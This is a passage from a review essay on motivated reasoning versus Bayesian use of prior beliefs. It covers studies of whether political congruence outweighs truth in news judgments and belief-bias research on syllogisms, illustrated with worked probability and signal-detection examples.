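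A single reminder at the start of a session would probably help much less than asking about the accuracy of every answer. Even asking every time would help only if the rater could recognize the falsehood once she considered it. Reminders may also add little for raters who are already judging accuracy. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) cites later work by Pennycook and colleagues, which found that reminders improved accuracy judgments only when combined with training in how misinformation misleads people. If raters carefully check every answer and still choose congruent falsehoods over incongruent truths, the cause must be something other than inattention, such as their priors or their stake in the answer.

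## The view that judges are using prior beliefs reasonably

Two people can think equally hard about a claim, want only the right answer, and still disagree because they started with different beliefs. A prior often summarizes earlier evidence, so ignoring it would mean ignoring that evidence. On this view, a partisan can reject an unwelcome truth without wishful thinking or group loyalty, just as someone might distrust a bathroom scale that gives a surprising reading.

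### Movement and verdict

Bayes' rule gives the belief that a judge who cares only about accuracy should hold after seeing new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the judge's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

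Suppose a claim is true, and one judge gives it an 80% chance while another gives it 20%. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first judge's odds rise from 4 to 12, a probability of about 92%. The second judge's odds rise from 1/4 to 3/4, or about 43%. Both have moved towards the truth, the first by 12 percentage points and the second by 23. But the second judge still says "false" if they have to answer "true" or "false".

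The truth advantage can therefore be measured in two ways. *Movement* is how far evidence shifts judges' beliefs towards the truth. The *verdict* is a judge's final answer, which is used to calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates. The second judge began with odds of 4 to 1 against the claim, so evidence could change the verdict only if it was more than four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first would change the verdict by raising the judge's belief in the claim to 69%. A debate experiment that recorded only verdicts would not detect the effect of the first piece.

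The two measures can give completely different results. For example, a judge might give every congruent claim an 80% chance of being true and every incongruent claim a 20% chance. The judge then sees one piece of evidence about each claim, which points to the right answer three times out of four.

| Claims | Belief before | Average belief after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent truths | 80% | 84% | Always "true" |
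| Congruent falsehoods | 80% | 66% | Always "true" |
| Incongruent truths | 20% | 34% | Always "false" |
| Incongruent falsehoods | 20% | 16% | Always "false" |

This judge accepts every congruent falsehood and no incongruent truths, which is the largest reversal possible. The verdicts show no sensitivity to truth, but the evidence did affect the judge's beliefs, which average about 18 points higher for true claims than for false ones in both sets.

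These verdicts may even be the best available. If 80% of the congruent claims and 20% of the incongruent ones are true, the judge is right 80% of the time, while someone who ignored the prior and followed the evidence would be right only 75% of the time. But experimenters often make half the claims in each set true, as Gawronski and colleagues did with their headlines. The same verdicts would then be right only half the time, so relying on prior beliefs can look like a bias in an experiment even when it works well in everyday life.

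However, this defense cannot hold for both parties. Claims that are congruent for Democrats are usually incongruent for Republicans. If Democrats think 80% of a set of claims are true and Republicans think 20% are, at least one party is badly wrong, even if everyone has reasoned soundly from the evidence they happened to see.

Such an error can last a long time. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* describes how people who use Bayesian updating struggle to abandon a false belief if they start out nearly certain of it, although they eventually do. A judge who gives a true claim a 1% chance of being true would need five independent pieces of evidence like those above, all supporting the claim, before answering "true".

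### Doubting the source

The judges discussed so far knew how strong the evidence was. News readers usually have to guess, because they are unsure how much to trust the source. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) points out that someone who reads a report that contradicts much of what she knows can reasonably conclude that the source is probably unreliable.

For example, suppose a judge gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and a source then reports that it is true. She thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable or worthless. A reliable source is right 90% of the time, and a worthless one says "true" or "false" at random. If she knew the source was reliable, the report would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and would raise her estimate to 69%, so she would judge the claim true. Since she is unsure, she has to average over the two possibilities. The report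 then has a 70% probability if the claim is true and a 30% probability if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.3. Her estimate rises only to 37%, and she judges the claim false.

The report also changes what she thinks of the source. Given her prior, a reliable source had a 26% chance of making this report and a worthless one had a 50% chance, so her confidence that the source is reliable falls from 50% to 34%. If she had given the claim an 80% chance, her confidence would have risen to 60%. The source's next report, on a different claim, would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 for a judge with the lower confidence and 2.8 for one with the higher. Democrats and Republicans could therefore come to trust different outlets even if none of them had a stake in the answer.

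But judges who have a stake in the conclusion could produce the same pattern. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* analyzes people who want to reach a particular conclusion and adjust their other beliefs to make it plausible. For example, someone who wants to think well of a politician may decide that a newspaper that criticizes the politician is biased.

### The identification problem

Researchers call the difficulty of telling a motive from a prior an *identification problem*: the data they collect fit two explanations equally well. Druckman and McGrath raised it in their 2019 review of the evidence on climate change opinions. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, shows how deep it goes. In that model, people trade off how pleasant a belief is against how far it departs from the accurate one. For a claim that is either true or false, the result is:

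odds the person believes = accurate odds × e^(v(true) − v(false))

Here v(true) and v(false) measure how much the person likes believing each answer, and e is about 2.72. The formula matches Bayes' rule, except that the person's preference for believing one answer over the other replaces the likelihood ratio.

Suppose one judge's evidence supports even odds on a claim, but wishful thinking multiplies those odds by four, so the judge gives the claim an 80% probability. A second judge reaches 80% from evidence alone. If both then use Bayes' rule to update on new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, both end at 92%. Researchers could measure their beliefs perfectly before and after the new evidence and still not know which judge had been wishful.

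In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that standard experimental designs often cannot show that political motives caused a judgment, because Democrats and Republicans differ in their prior beliefs as well as in what they have at stake.

The way researchers measure motives often makes this worse. Hutmacher, Altenmüller and Winter (2025), in *Cure or curse?*, list studies that used people's prior attitudes, political ideology or general worldview as a proxy for their motivation. But a person's prior attitude towards gun control may reflect what they want to believe about guns, and it also reflects what they have learned about them. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) describes motivated reasoning as a slant towards people's existing positions on issues, but an accurate judge whose positions rest on evidence would show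 such a slant too.

Randomly assigning party labels does not fully separate loyalty from reasonable use of prior beliefs. In the first experiment in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025), Americans considered real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, and the researchers randomly varied which party's endorsements they saw. An endorsement from a participant's own party influenced how she said she would vote more than twice as much as a reason in favor of the proposition did. Participants also found reasons more persuasive when the reasons supported their existing view. Loyalty could explain both results, but as Little and Nunnari note, so could a sincere belief that one's party supports better policies.

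Researchers can measure people's priors and control for them statistically. Bago and colleagues say that if this eliminates a link between identity and judgment, the link is not positive evidence of motivated reasoning. But it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning either, because a prior may itself be the product of earlier motivated reasoning, as Thaler (2020) observes in *The Fake News Effect*. If party loyalty shaped a Republican's beliefs about climate change ten years ago, controlling for those beliefs removes part of the effect of loyalty.

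Little and Nunnari point out that researchers need to know the correct likelihood ratio, as well as the prior, before they can say that someone responded wrongly to evidence. A judge who moves from 20% to only 25% after reading a study has treated it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The judge may be stubborn, or may have fairly assessed a weak study. With political news, it is often hard to tell which, because the news rarely comes with a known error rate.

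In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree that the remedy is to vary people's motives experimentally, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. The mock lawsuit described earlier shows how this might be done, since it randomly assigned people a stake before they read the same file.

### When relying on a prior is an error

Hahn and Harris (2014) stress in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* that measuring bias requires a model of the best possible judgment, because an experimenter's intuition about what is rational can be wrong. The judge who stayed below 50% after seeing good evidence applied Bayes' rule correctly, despite looking stubborn. The same standard also shows where a prior does lead people into error.

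People's prior beliefs can affect how they judge a question even when those beliefs are irrelevant to it. One example is the argument that all dogs are animals and some animals bark, so some dogs bark. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, which would still be true if seals were the only animals that barked. Someone who calls the argument valid because dogs do bark shows *belief bias*, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Knowing that dogs bark is a good reason to accept the conclusion, but it is irrelevant to whether the argument is valid.

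Even when the question is whether a claim is true, a judge should count the prior only once. Bayes' rule already includes it, so the weight of new evidence should not also depend on whether the evidence agrees with the prior. People who give more weight to evidence that agrees with their prior can remain stuck on a wrong estimate despite seeing evidence against it, according to *Is ideologically motivated reasoning rational?*, a post from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project.

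For example, a judge who starts out 20% confident in a claim might multiply the likelihood ratio of each piece of supporting evidence by her initial odds of 1/4. She would then treat a ratio of 3 as 0.75, so evidence for the claim would make her doubt it more. After three pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3, she would be about 10% confident, while Bayes' rule would have taken her to 87%.

This mistake is easy to make when a judge distrusts a source. The judge in the earlier example used her prior once, and ended with 37% confidence in the claim and 34% confidence in the source's reliability. If she had first cut her trust in the source to 34% because of the surprising report, and then used that lower figure to weigh the same report, she would have ended with about 30% confidence in the claim.

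People may also give new evidence too little weight regardless of which side it favors. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, measured each input to Bayes' rule and concluded that people learn political facts as "cautious Bayesians", who move in the right direction but not as far as they should. In Little's model, a person who gives evidence half its proper weight would go from 20% to 30% in the first worked example, instead of to 43%. This caution departs from Bayes' rule but doesn't require a political motive. It becomes confirmation bias if people discount only the evidence that contradicts what they believe.

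### Whether the Bayesian account can fit any result

Any single change of mind is consistent with Bayes' rule for some likelihood ratio. If someone reads a study that supports a claim and her confidence in the claim falls from 20% to 10%, a defender of the Bayesian account can say she distrusted the source enough to treat its support as evidence against the claim. A defender who can choose the prior and the likelihood ratio after seeing the results can explain almost any result.

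Researchers can test the account when they fix these inputs in advance. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) did this in *Bayesian or biased?* by comparing people's final beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, instead builds a model of motivated reasoning on top of a Bayesian one, so researchers can state precisely what a motive would add.

Some predictions of Bayesian updating can be tested without knowing the likelihood ratio. Since multiplication gives the same answer in any order, a Bayesian who sees a party endorsement and then an argument should end up with the same belief as one who sees the argument first. Little and Nunnari use this as a test for motivated reasoning. If the order did change people's final beliefs, that would count against perfect Bayesian updating, but it would not prove motivated reasoning, because people also tend to remember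 the first and last things they see.

*Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that people who learn from the same public information and follow Bayes' rule can move apart on each of several issues and stay apart. However, some patterns across combinations of issues are impossible under Bayes' rule or cannot last. Suppose two people are estimating whether the costs of climate change and of immigration are each low or high. If their estimates of the chance that both are low kept moving apart, and so did their estimates of the chance that both are high, something other than Bayesian updating would have to be the cause. Polarization on a single issue is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning, though commentators often treat it as a sign of irrationality.

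Outside politics, *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reports that people who estimated their risk of various hazards and then saw new information revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news. The paper's simulated Bayesians, who had no preference, showed no such optimism. But some Bayesian simulations in an earlier study by Shah and colleagues gave different results, so researchers who agree to use Bayes' rule can still disagree about what an unbiased judge would have done.

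## Does political agreement outweigh truth?

If political agreement affects partisans' judgments more than truth does, they will find a false claim that fits their politics more persuasive than a true one that doesn't. Researchers have measured both effects many times. In most studies, truth mattered several times as much as political agreement, but in one study from the run-up to the 2020 US presidential election, political agreement mattered about twice as much as truth.

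### Evidence that truth usually wins

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, combining 303 effect sizes from 67 articles. In these studies, 194,438 people in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of false news that fact-checkers had debunked. On average, they rated true news as 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news, and 298 of the 303 estimates showed a difference in the same direction.

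In 31 samples from 14 papers, people judged both politically congruent and incongruent headlines. Pfänder and Altay detected no difference in discernment between the two (0.08 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.17). Congruence did affect *skepticism bias*, their term for how far ratings of true news fall short of the top of the scale minus how far ratings of false news rise above the bottom. A positive score means people err more by doubting truths than by believing falsehoods. The score was −0.20 for congruent news, which is not clearly different from zero, and 0.58 for incongruent news, a gap of 0.78.

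That gap of 0.78 is not directly comparable to the 1.12 effect of truth, because the skepticism score counts a shift in ratings twice. If someone rates every incongruent headline one point lower, their ratings move one point further from the ideal on the true headlines and one point closer on the false ones, so the score changes by two points. Congruence therefore shifted the average rating by about 0.39 standard deviations, half of 0.78, and truth had nearly three times as much effect. By this estimate, people rated incongruent truths about 0.7 standard deviations higher than congruent falsehoods. The estimate is rough because the 1.12 comes from all the studies, not just those that compared congruent with incongruent news.

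*Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (Clemm von Hohenberg, 2023) used 80 political news items drawn at random, whereas most researchers choose their headlines by hand. Half came from about 775,000 articles on Google News and half from 710 items that fact-checkers had reviewed. In June 2020, 1,393 Americans each rated the accuracy of eight items from 0 to 6. True items scored 0.86 points higher than false ones, while items that agreed with the reader's politics scored only 0.14 points higher than items that disagreed. Political agreement had the most influence on people who called themselves extremely liberal, but even for them its estimated effect was 0.56 points, compared with 1.13 for truth.

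Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, tested how well Americans know the main political news. Journalists chose the month's three most important stories about the federal government. The researchers mixed these with three false stories, which either the journalists had invented or Snopes had debunked. Participants had 60 seconds to pick the three true stories, and earned $1 if they got all three right. From several thousand people's answers, Angelucci and Prat estimate that 82% would pick the true story from a typical pair of one true and one false. About 47% would put the odds at 9 to 1 or better in favor of the true story, 3% would do so for the false one, and the other half would be less sure.

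Party loyalty had little effect on whether people picked the true story. When the alternative was a neutral falsehood, partisans would pick a true story 84% of the time if it was very favorable to their party and 80% of the time if it was very unfavorable. In Angelucci and Prat's model, partisans are also more likely to pick a false story if it favors their party, but they would still pick a very unfavorable truth over a very favorable falsehood about 78% of the time. Differences between social groups were much larger. Older, college-educated White men with high incomes were 18 percentage points more likely to pick the true story than younger, nonwhite women with low incomes and no degree.

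These true stories were the biggest of the month, so many participants had probably heard them already. The 82% therefore partly reflects how closely people follow the news, and is weaker evidence of how well they would judge an unfamiliar claim. People relied more on politics as the news got older. After two months, the share who would pick a neutral true story fell from 82% to 77%, and the gap between very favorable and very unfavorable true stories grew from 4 points to 6.

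### Evidence that politics can win

Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, found a reversal, in which political agreement outweighed truth. Before the 2020 election, they studied two samples of American adults, one of about 630 people and one of about 1,100. They looked for patterns in the first sample, then tested them on the second using a preregistered plan. Most participants saw real and fake headlines about Donald Trump, along with nonpolitical ones, and rated how likely each was to be true on a scale from 1 to 5. A headline counted as congruent if it suited the participant's view of Trump.

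In the second sample, political congruence raised ratings by 1.17 points and truth raised them by 0.51. As a result, people rated congruent fake headlines 0.65 points higher than incongruent real ones. The effects were nearly the same in the first sample, at 1.10 and 0.49.

| Study | Unit | Effect of truth | Effect of congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfänder and Altay | Standard deviations | 1.12 | About 0.39 |
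| Clemm von Hohenberg | Points on a scale from 0 to 6 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Schwalbe and colleagues, second sample | Points on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.51 | 1.17 |

Political congruence outweighed truth, but the size of the gap depends on how the two are compared. When Schwalbe and colleagues put both into a single statistical model, congruence had 2.2 times the effect of truth. The effect of congruence also varied more from person to person than the effect of truth did. Dividing each effect by its variation across people lowers the ratio to 1.5 in the first sample and about 1.4 in the second.

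The reversal also appears in the measures from signal detection theory. Schwalbe and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more as accepting a headline. On that basis, average truth sensitivity in the second sample was 0.34 and congruence bias was about 0.70, which is easily large enough for a reversal. Both figures would probably be higher if each person had judged more headlines, because the standard adjustment for scores of 0% and 100% pulls estimates towards zero when they are based on few answers.

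### Why the estimates disagree

The most important difference is probably how obvious the falsehoods were. Schwalbe and colleagues wrote their own fake headlines, some outlandish and others more plausible. In their first sample, people rated real headlines 0.84 points higher than the outlandish fakes but only 0.14 points higher than the plausible ones. Congruence also had a larger effect on ratings of the plausible fakes (1.20 points) than of the outlandish ones (0.88). With only the outlandish fakes, the reversal almost vanished, and partisans rated congruent fakes just 0.11 standard deviations above incongruent truths.

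Pfänder and Altay, by contrast, left out nearly all studies in which researchers had invented the false news. Most of the false news in their analysis came from fact-checking sites and may have been easier to recognize because some participants could have seen it debunked. In three papers, researchers avoided this problem by collecting headlines automatically and asking people to judge them soon after publication. Those participants were worse at telling true news from false than participants in the average study, and they erred by believing too much instead of too little. The truth advantage for ordinary news may therefore be smaller than 1.12 standard deviations.

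A truth can also be hard to believe for reasons unrelated to politics. In one of Angelucci and Prat's quizzes, 45% of people picked a false story that a case about vaping would reach the Supreme Court, while 36% picked a true story that an envoy had brought the White House evidence of farmers' frustration over biofuel policy. Party loyalty is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because it had little effect in these quizzes.

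The choice of headlines also affects how much congruence matters. Researchers studying partisanship usually choose headlines with a clear slant, but much political news has only a mild one. This may be why congruence mattered so little in Clemm von Hohenberg's random sample. By contrast, the political headlines that Schwalbe and colleagues used were all about Trump, a divisive figure. When they sorted participants by party instead of by their view of Trump, the effect of congruence fell from 0.97 standard deviations to 0.82.

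Nine of their 12 fake headlines were about Trump's character, while all the real ones were about his performance and policies. Some of the measured effect of truth could therefore be an effect of topic.

Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* reports two further explanations from Geoffrey Cohen, the study's senior author. Earlier studies showed people which outlet had published a story and told them what the research was about. Schwalbe and colleagues hid the sources and said the study was about memory and communication. The cover story could matter if people try harder when they know they are being tested on spotting falsehoods. Hiding the sources is a less convincing explanation, because Pfänder and Altay found no clear difference in discernment between studies that showed sources and studies that did not.

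Partisan cues can remain even when no outlet is named. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) asked 1,353 Argentines to judge 30 statements by politicians, showing each politician's name and photograph but no outlet. Acceptance thresholds differed by about 1.3 between statements one standard deviation more congruent than average and statements one standard deviation less congruent. Participants would therefore have needed a truth sensitivity above 1.3 to accept a true statement at the less congruent level more often than a false one at the more congruent level.

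The rating scale may matter as well. The average effect of truth was 1.28 standard deviations in studies with a four-point scale, 0.91 in those with a yes-or-no question, and 0.87 in those with a six-point scale. These studies also used different headlines, so the scale may not be the cause. But a scale with several points records differences that a yes-or-no question would miss. Someone who rates a congruent falsehood 2 out of 5 and an incongruent truth 1 out of 5 probably believes neither, yet these answers contribute to a reversal in the average ratings. This can't fully explain the result of Schwalbe and colleagues, since they found the same pattern after converting ratings to acceptances and rejections.

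### Elections

Timing is another likely cause. In *Beliefs About Political News in the Run-up to an Election* (2024), Angelucci, Gutmann and Prat compare quizzes from ordinary months with one they ran a few days before the 2020 election. Participants again had to tell true stories from false ones. They were 4% more likely to pick the true story if it favored their party in ordinary months, and 11% more likely just before the election. Nieman Lab's *Are people more likely to accurately evaluate misinformation* (2024) reports that the gap between very favorable and very unfavorable stories grew from 7 percentage points to 17.

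The increase occurred even though participants could earn money for correct answers. It was not confined to declared party members. Baskin reports in *In election cycles, voters tend to believe news that confirms their biases* that independents who leaned towards a party were often just as partisan. The identity view predicts this increase, because a campaign gives people more reason to defend their side. But campaigns also expose people to a lot of one-sided information, which could strengthen their priors.

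The election quiz covered news from the previous two years, and people rely more on politics when judging old news. The researchers' model adjusts for each story's age, but the comparison still depends on one quiz before one election, so some of the increase could come from the particular stories in it. Schwalbe and colleagues collected their data before the same election, which probably made their effect of congruence larger than it would have been in a quieter year.

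### Rejecting truths and accepting falsehoods

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that people resist unwelcome truths more strongly than they fall for welcome falsehoods. In their second sample, political agreement raised ratings of real headlines by 1.27 points and of fake headlines by 1.07.

This difference of 0.20 points has another interpretation. If congruence raises ratings of real headlines by 0.20 points more than ratings of fake ones, the gap between real and fake is 0.20 points wider for congruent headlines. People were therefore slightly better at telling real from fake when the headlines suited their politics. Pennycook and Rand had treated the same pattern as evidence against motivated reasoning. The pattern is consistent with both interpretations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

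It is not well established that political agreement raises ratings of truths more than ratings of falsehoods. Pfänder and Altay did not detect this difference across 31 samples. Clemm von Hohenberg's estimates pointed the other way, with agreement adding about 0.23 points to ratings of falsehoods and 0.07 to ratings of truths, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

Pfänder and Altay make a related argument from their skepticism scores, which suggest that people are too skeptical of news that conflicts with their politics but not gullible about news that agrees with them. If so, encouraging people to be more open to the other side's news would help more than warning them about their own side's. But these scores measure the distance from a perfect rating, and they depend on how believable the chosen headlines are. Researchers need to compare partisans with people who favor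 neither side to find out whether partisans raise their ratings of welcome news or lower their ratings of unwelcome news.

The first sample in Schwalbe and colleagues' study included 63 people who neither supported nor opposed Trump, and they rated both pro-Trump and anti-Trump headlines about 2.5 on average. Supporters and opponents rated headlines that fit their views 3.28 and those that didn't 2.18. Partisans therefore rated welcome headlines about 0.8 points higher than the neutral group did, and unwelcome ones only 0.3 points lower. This suggests that credulity was a larger problem than excessive doubt, though people without a view of Trump may also follow the news less closely.

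### Left and right

The choice of headlines also makes it hard to say whether liberals or conservatives are more biased. In Clemm von Hohenberg's random sample, extremely liberal people rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, compared with only 0.60 points for extremely conservative people. But whether an item suited their politics influenced liberals more. Both differences tended to disappear when Clemm von Hohenberg analyzed subsets with an even balance of liberal and conservative items. The false items in the full sample had leaned conservative, so conservatives had seen more falsehoods that suited them.

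Even when a study uses a balanced set of headlines, its result can depend on which headlines were selected. Pennycook and Rand had reported that Clinton supporters were better than Trump supporters at telling true headlines from false ones. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalyzed their data 500 times, each time using a random 16 of the 24 headlines and keeping the balance. Democrats were significantly better in only 49.2% of these analyses.

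The evidence on which side is more prone to reversals is also mixed, so it is not good evidence that the sides inherently differ. Schwalbe and colleagues report some signs of a stronger effect among Trump's supporters. But when people judged whether headlines were true, the reversal was larger for his opponents in the first sample and equally large for both groups in the second. Ditto and colleagues found nearly equal bias on the two sides.

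### When to expect a reversal

For political congruence to outweigh truth in a typical headline study, its effect would have to almost triple, or the effect of truth would have to fall by about two-thirds. The quiz results suggest that an election could multiply the effect of congruence by about 2.5. That would raise it from 0.39 standard deviations to roughly 1, just below the 1.12 for truth. Congruence would then outweigh truth if the falsehoods were somewhat more plausible. This estimate is crude because it applies a multiplier from one kind of test to results from another.

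Political agreement is unlikely to outweigh truth when the true story reports a major event most people have heard about. In February 2020, 95% of quiz-takers correctly picked the story that the Senate had acquitted Trump, although many of them would have preferred a different outcome. It is also unlikely to outweigh truth when the falsehood is absurd or the news has only a mild political slant.

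Political agreement is most likely to outweigh truth when a claim is unfamiliar but plausible and concerns someone the judge strongly supports or opposes, especially during a campaign. Schwalbe and colleagues found this effect in a study that combined plausible false claims, a divisive politician and an approaching election. The study doesn't show whether all three conditions were necessary.

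## Do believable conclusions make people worse at judging arguments?

The judges in the headline studies had to decide whether a claim was true. A juror, or anyone listening to a debate, also has to decide whether an argument supports its conclusion. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, can interfere with this. Psychologists have mostly studied it with short logic problems about things like dogs, cigarettes and drinks, where the rules of logic determine the right answer. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues note in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2018) that the beliefs involved are not especially important to the people reasoning. Any bias is therefore more likely to come from a prior than from loyalty or wishful thinking.

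The bias is large, and in some experiments people accept bad arguments for believable conclusions more often than good arguments for unbelievable ones. Psychologists disagree about the cause, but most of the evidence now suggests that believable conclusions make people more willing to accept an argument and do not, on average, make them worse at telling good arguments from bad.

### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

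An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises don't have to be true in fact. A *syllogism* is an argument in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories, such as cigarettes, addictive things and cheap things. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, wrote syllogisms whose conclusions changed from believable to unbelievable when two of the terms swapped places. Here is one set, in slightly simpler words:

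| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

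In the top left argument, the cheap addictive things cannot be cigarettes, because no cigarettes are cheap. The argument below it reaches the same true conclusion, but its premises do not guarantee it, because they could also hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

In the first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged one argument of each kind. The premises appeared in news-style passages of about 80 words. Students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The second experiment, with 64 students, varied whether people read a full passage or only the premises, and whether they explained their reasoning aloud. Neither made a detectable difference. In the third, 32 students judged eight arguments each, and the instructions stressed that they should say "yes" only if the conclusion followed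 from the passage. The table shows the percentage of arguments they accepted.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Second (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Third (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Average across students | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

Psychologists usually quote the figures in the last row, where students accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones. The size of this reversal depends heavily on the first experiment, where the gap was 46 points, compared with 4 in the second and 14 in the third. Without the first experiment, the average gap falls from 15 points to about 7.

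Later experiments of the same kind have not always found a reversal. Rotello and Heit's *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias* (2014) reports a 2010 experiment in which people accepted 68% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 61% of invalid arguments with believable ones. Belief bias itself appears much more reliably than the reversal.

Judging an argument by its conclusion often makes sense outside the laboratory. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. Someone who knows that all cigarettes are addictive can therefore tell that something is wrong with the top right argument, and she is right not to be persuaded. But the students had to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premises, so she would make a mistake only if she said that it didn't.

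### Worse reasoning or a lower threshold?

Validity affected students' judgments less when the conclusion was believable. On average, students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 18 percentage points when the conclusions were believable and by 46 points when they were unbelievable. For almost three decades, most psychologists took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they doubt.

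Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. According to the *selective scrutiny* account, people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. According to the *misinterpreted necessity* account, people do not fully understand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so they rely on their beliefs when the premises allow a conclusion without guaranteeing it. That would explain why belief mattered most for invalid arguments, because the invalid conclusions in these experiments were all possible given the premises.

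A third theory resembles Kruglanski's idea of freezing. In this theory, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is also true. If it is and they believe it, they stop. If they don't believe it, they look for another situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Because of this extra search, they would catch more invalid arguments when they don't believe the conclusion.

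The students' spoken explanations gave these theories some support. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers to a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Of the 29 who accepted the argument, 24 mentioned both relevant premises, compared with one of the 19 who rejected it. But Evans and colleagues warn that people may have chosen an answer first and then found reasons for it.

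The conflict between logic and belief also seems to occur within each person, who may follow either one. It is unlikely that some students were simply logical and others simply relied on belief, because accepting one valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion made students little more likely to accept another. In the third experiment, each student judged two such arguments. Of the 16 who accepted one, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected that one, 8 accepted the other.

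In 2010 the psychologists Chad Dubé, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that the effect these theories tried to explain was not real. They thought believable conclusions lower the acceptance threshold but leave truth sensitivity (here, how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones) unchanged. They attributed the shrinking gap between acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments to measuring the difference in percentage points.

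Their experiment shows how this could happen. When the conclusions were believable, people accepted 86% of valid arguments and 61% of invalid ones, a gap of 25 points. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 68% of valid arguments and 32% of invalid ones, a gap of 36 points. At least two explanations fit these results.

The first is that people either work out the answer or guess. If they work it out for 25% of the arguments with believable conclusions and guess "valid" for 81% of the rest, they will accept 86% of the valid arguments and 61% of the invalid ones. If they work it out for 36% of the arguments with unbelievable conclusions and guess "valid" for half of the rest, they will accept 68% of the valid arguments and 32% of the invalid ones. On this account, people reason worse when the conclusion is believable.

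The second account comes from signal detection theory. Suppose people distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well for both kinds of conclusion (d′ = 0.87), but their threshold for accepting an argument is 0.68 lower when the conclusion is believable. They will then accept 87% of valid and 60% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 67% and 33% with unbelievable ones. These figures are within about a point of the real ones. The gap between valid and invalid arguments is smaller for believable conclusions because someone who already accepts most valid arguments has few left to accept, so lowering the threshold further mostly adds invalid ones.

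### What an ROC curve shows

The two accounts make different predictions about what happens as people become more willing to say "valid". Researchers can test these predictions with a *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, which plots the percentage of valid arguments a person accepts against the percentage of invalid arguments they accept, at a series of thresholds.

Researchers usually draw the curve from confidence ratings. Suppose people rate each argument from 1 ("sure it is invalid") to 6 ("sure it is valid"). The researcher first counts only ratings of 6 as acceptances and plots the resulting percentages as a point. Counting ratings of 5 and 6 gives a second point, further up and to the right, which shows what the same people would have accepted with a lower threshold. Continuing down to a rating of 2 gives five points in all.

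The better a person is at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, the closer their curve is to the top left corner, which represents accepting every valid argument and no invalid one. If believable conclusions only lower the threshold for accepting an argument, the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions should lie on the same curve, with the believable ones further to the right. If believable conclusions make reasoning worse, their points should lie on a lower curve.

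The graph's shape determines which points represent equal reasoning ability. In the simple guessing account, people who guess "valid" more often accept more valid and more invalid arguments by the same amount, so the gap between the two acceptance rates stays the same and the graph is a straight line. Any difference in the gap must then reflect a difference in reasoning. In signal detection theory, the graph is curved, and the gap can change while ability stays the same. Dubé and colleagues found curved graphs, and their points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on roughly the same curve.

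They also produced a similar pattern without believable content. In another experiment, they gave two groups the same abstract syllogisms, half of them valid, but told one group that 85% were valid and the other that only 15% were. The first group accepted 79% of valid and 67% of invalid arguments, and the second accepted 55% and 31%. The gap between valid and invalid arguments was half as large in the first group, which also accepted invalid arguments more often than the second group accepted valid ones. The researchers had changed only people's expectations, and no one had a stake in the arguments or a belief about their conclusions.

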